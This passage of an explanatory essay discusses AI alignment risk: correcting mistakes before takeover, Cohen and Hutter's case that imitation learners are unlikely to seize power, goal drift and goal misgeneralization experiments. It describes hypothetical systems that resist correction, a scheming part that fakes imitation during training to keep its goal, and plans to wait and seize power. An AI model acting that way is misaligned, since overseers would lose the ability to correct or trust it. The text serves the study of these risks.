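Grace also considers whether people could correct mistakes in time. If an AI system suddenly took over the world, it might no longer be possible to change the goals it had at that moment. If AI systems gained influence gradually and people could still modify them, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected mistakes as fast as the systems gained influence. A small error would then be most dangerous if it led a system to resist correction.

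### Whether imitated behaviour survives greater power

An agent can create unfamiliar conditions by becoming more capable. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was too unskilled to deplete the trees, so chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

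That agent learned from rewards. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained to imitate people is different. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. A more advanced imitator should copy people better, which should make this outcome less likely.

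Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is that an imitator could contain a part with its own goal. This part would copy people during training to keep its parameters unchanged, then pursue its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would need to believe it was running on a computer in a lasting outside world, which is not necessary for predicting the next human action.

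They add that the scheming part could not protect itself from being trained away. While it was pretending, it would only pass on the output of another part that works out what a person would do. A fixed connection could do the same, so training would tend to replace the scheming part with something more useful.

Another argument is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "act as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and seize power to follow it. Cohen and Hutter answer that even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success, and that an advanced imitator should notice the difference.

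This is a good case against the idea that better imitation by itself leads to disaster, but it depends on the imitation staying accurate in the situations that matter. A system with far more power than any person would face situations that no demonstrator had experienced, where copying errors can compound.

Cohen and Hutter also do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning. A system that learns from rewards may understand what people want, but it chooses actions to get the reward. Current frontier models learn from both imitation and rewards, so the argument covers only part of their training.

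Good behaviour in current models is some evidence about how later ones will behave, but the strength of that evidence depends on what causes the behaviour. A reader of Davis's sequel, *the standard analogy*, complains that Simplicia cites progress in making machines act like people without seeming to know why this should reassure Doomimir. The progress would reassure him if the cause of the good behaviour were likely to persist as the systems became more powerful.

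### Drift in both directions

Another worry is that a system with good goals will drift away from them as it learns or goes through further training. But if goals change easily, bad ones should change too, and anyone who expects only good goals to drift has to explain why. For example, a system that secretly planned to wait years for a chance to seize power would have to keep that plan through every round of retraining.

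One possible explanation is that few possible goals are good. Suppose that 1% of possible goals are acceptable, and that each round of training has a 10% chance of replacing a system's goal with a random one. After ten rounds, a system that began with an acceptable goal has a 36% chance of having one, and a system that began with a bad goal has a 0.7% chance. Each system has a 65% chance of losing its original goal during those rounds, so a long-term plan is equally hard to preserve in either case, but a bad goal will usually be replaced by another bad one.

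Real training is not a random draw, since developers choose it to improve behaviour. Changes to Brown and Young's agents were not random either. The researchers gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

They fitted these scores to three-quarters of the object pairs. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. A simple model of the training history also predicted the agents' preferences well. The agents were tiny networks in mazes, so these results are weak evidence about frontier systems. If early goals also persist in those systems, good early training will have lasting benefits, but mistakes in early training will be harder to remove.

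### Robust skill with the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues produced a failure of skill and a failure of goals in the same agent. They trained it to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could discover by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and kept losing points, although it could see the penalties. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this agent's skill made its result worse.

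| | Goal still right | Goal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill holds up** | The system works as intended | The system competently pursues the wrong thing |
| **Skill breaks down** | The system fails at its task | The system pursues the wrong thing badly |

Yudkowsky and Soares warn about a system with robust skills and the wrong goal. Brittle skills can limit the harm that a system with the wrong goal does. An attempt to seize power would involve many situations unlike any in training, and a system that became confused in them would probably fail. A brittle system could still cause serious accidents, and this protection weakens as skills become more robust.

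Making an agent's skills more robust does not necessarily correct its goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran through new levels well because they had trained on levels with widely varied layouts and obstacles. That variety did not teach them to seek the coin, because the coin's position never varied.

Brittle skill is not evidence of a bad goal, because a model that fails on a typo may still have been pursuing the goal its developers intended. Handling every typo also does not show that a model has that goal. To learn about a system's goal, researchers need to test it in situations where the intended goal and a plausible substitute call for different actions, and where the system is capable of either.
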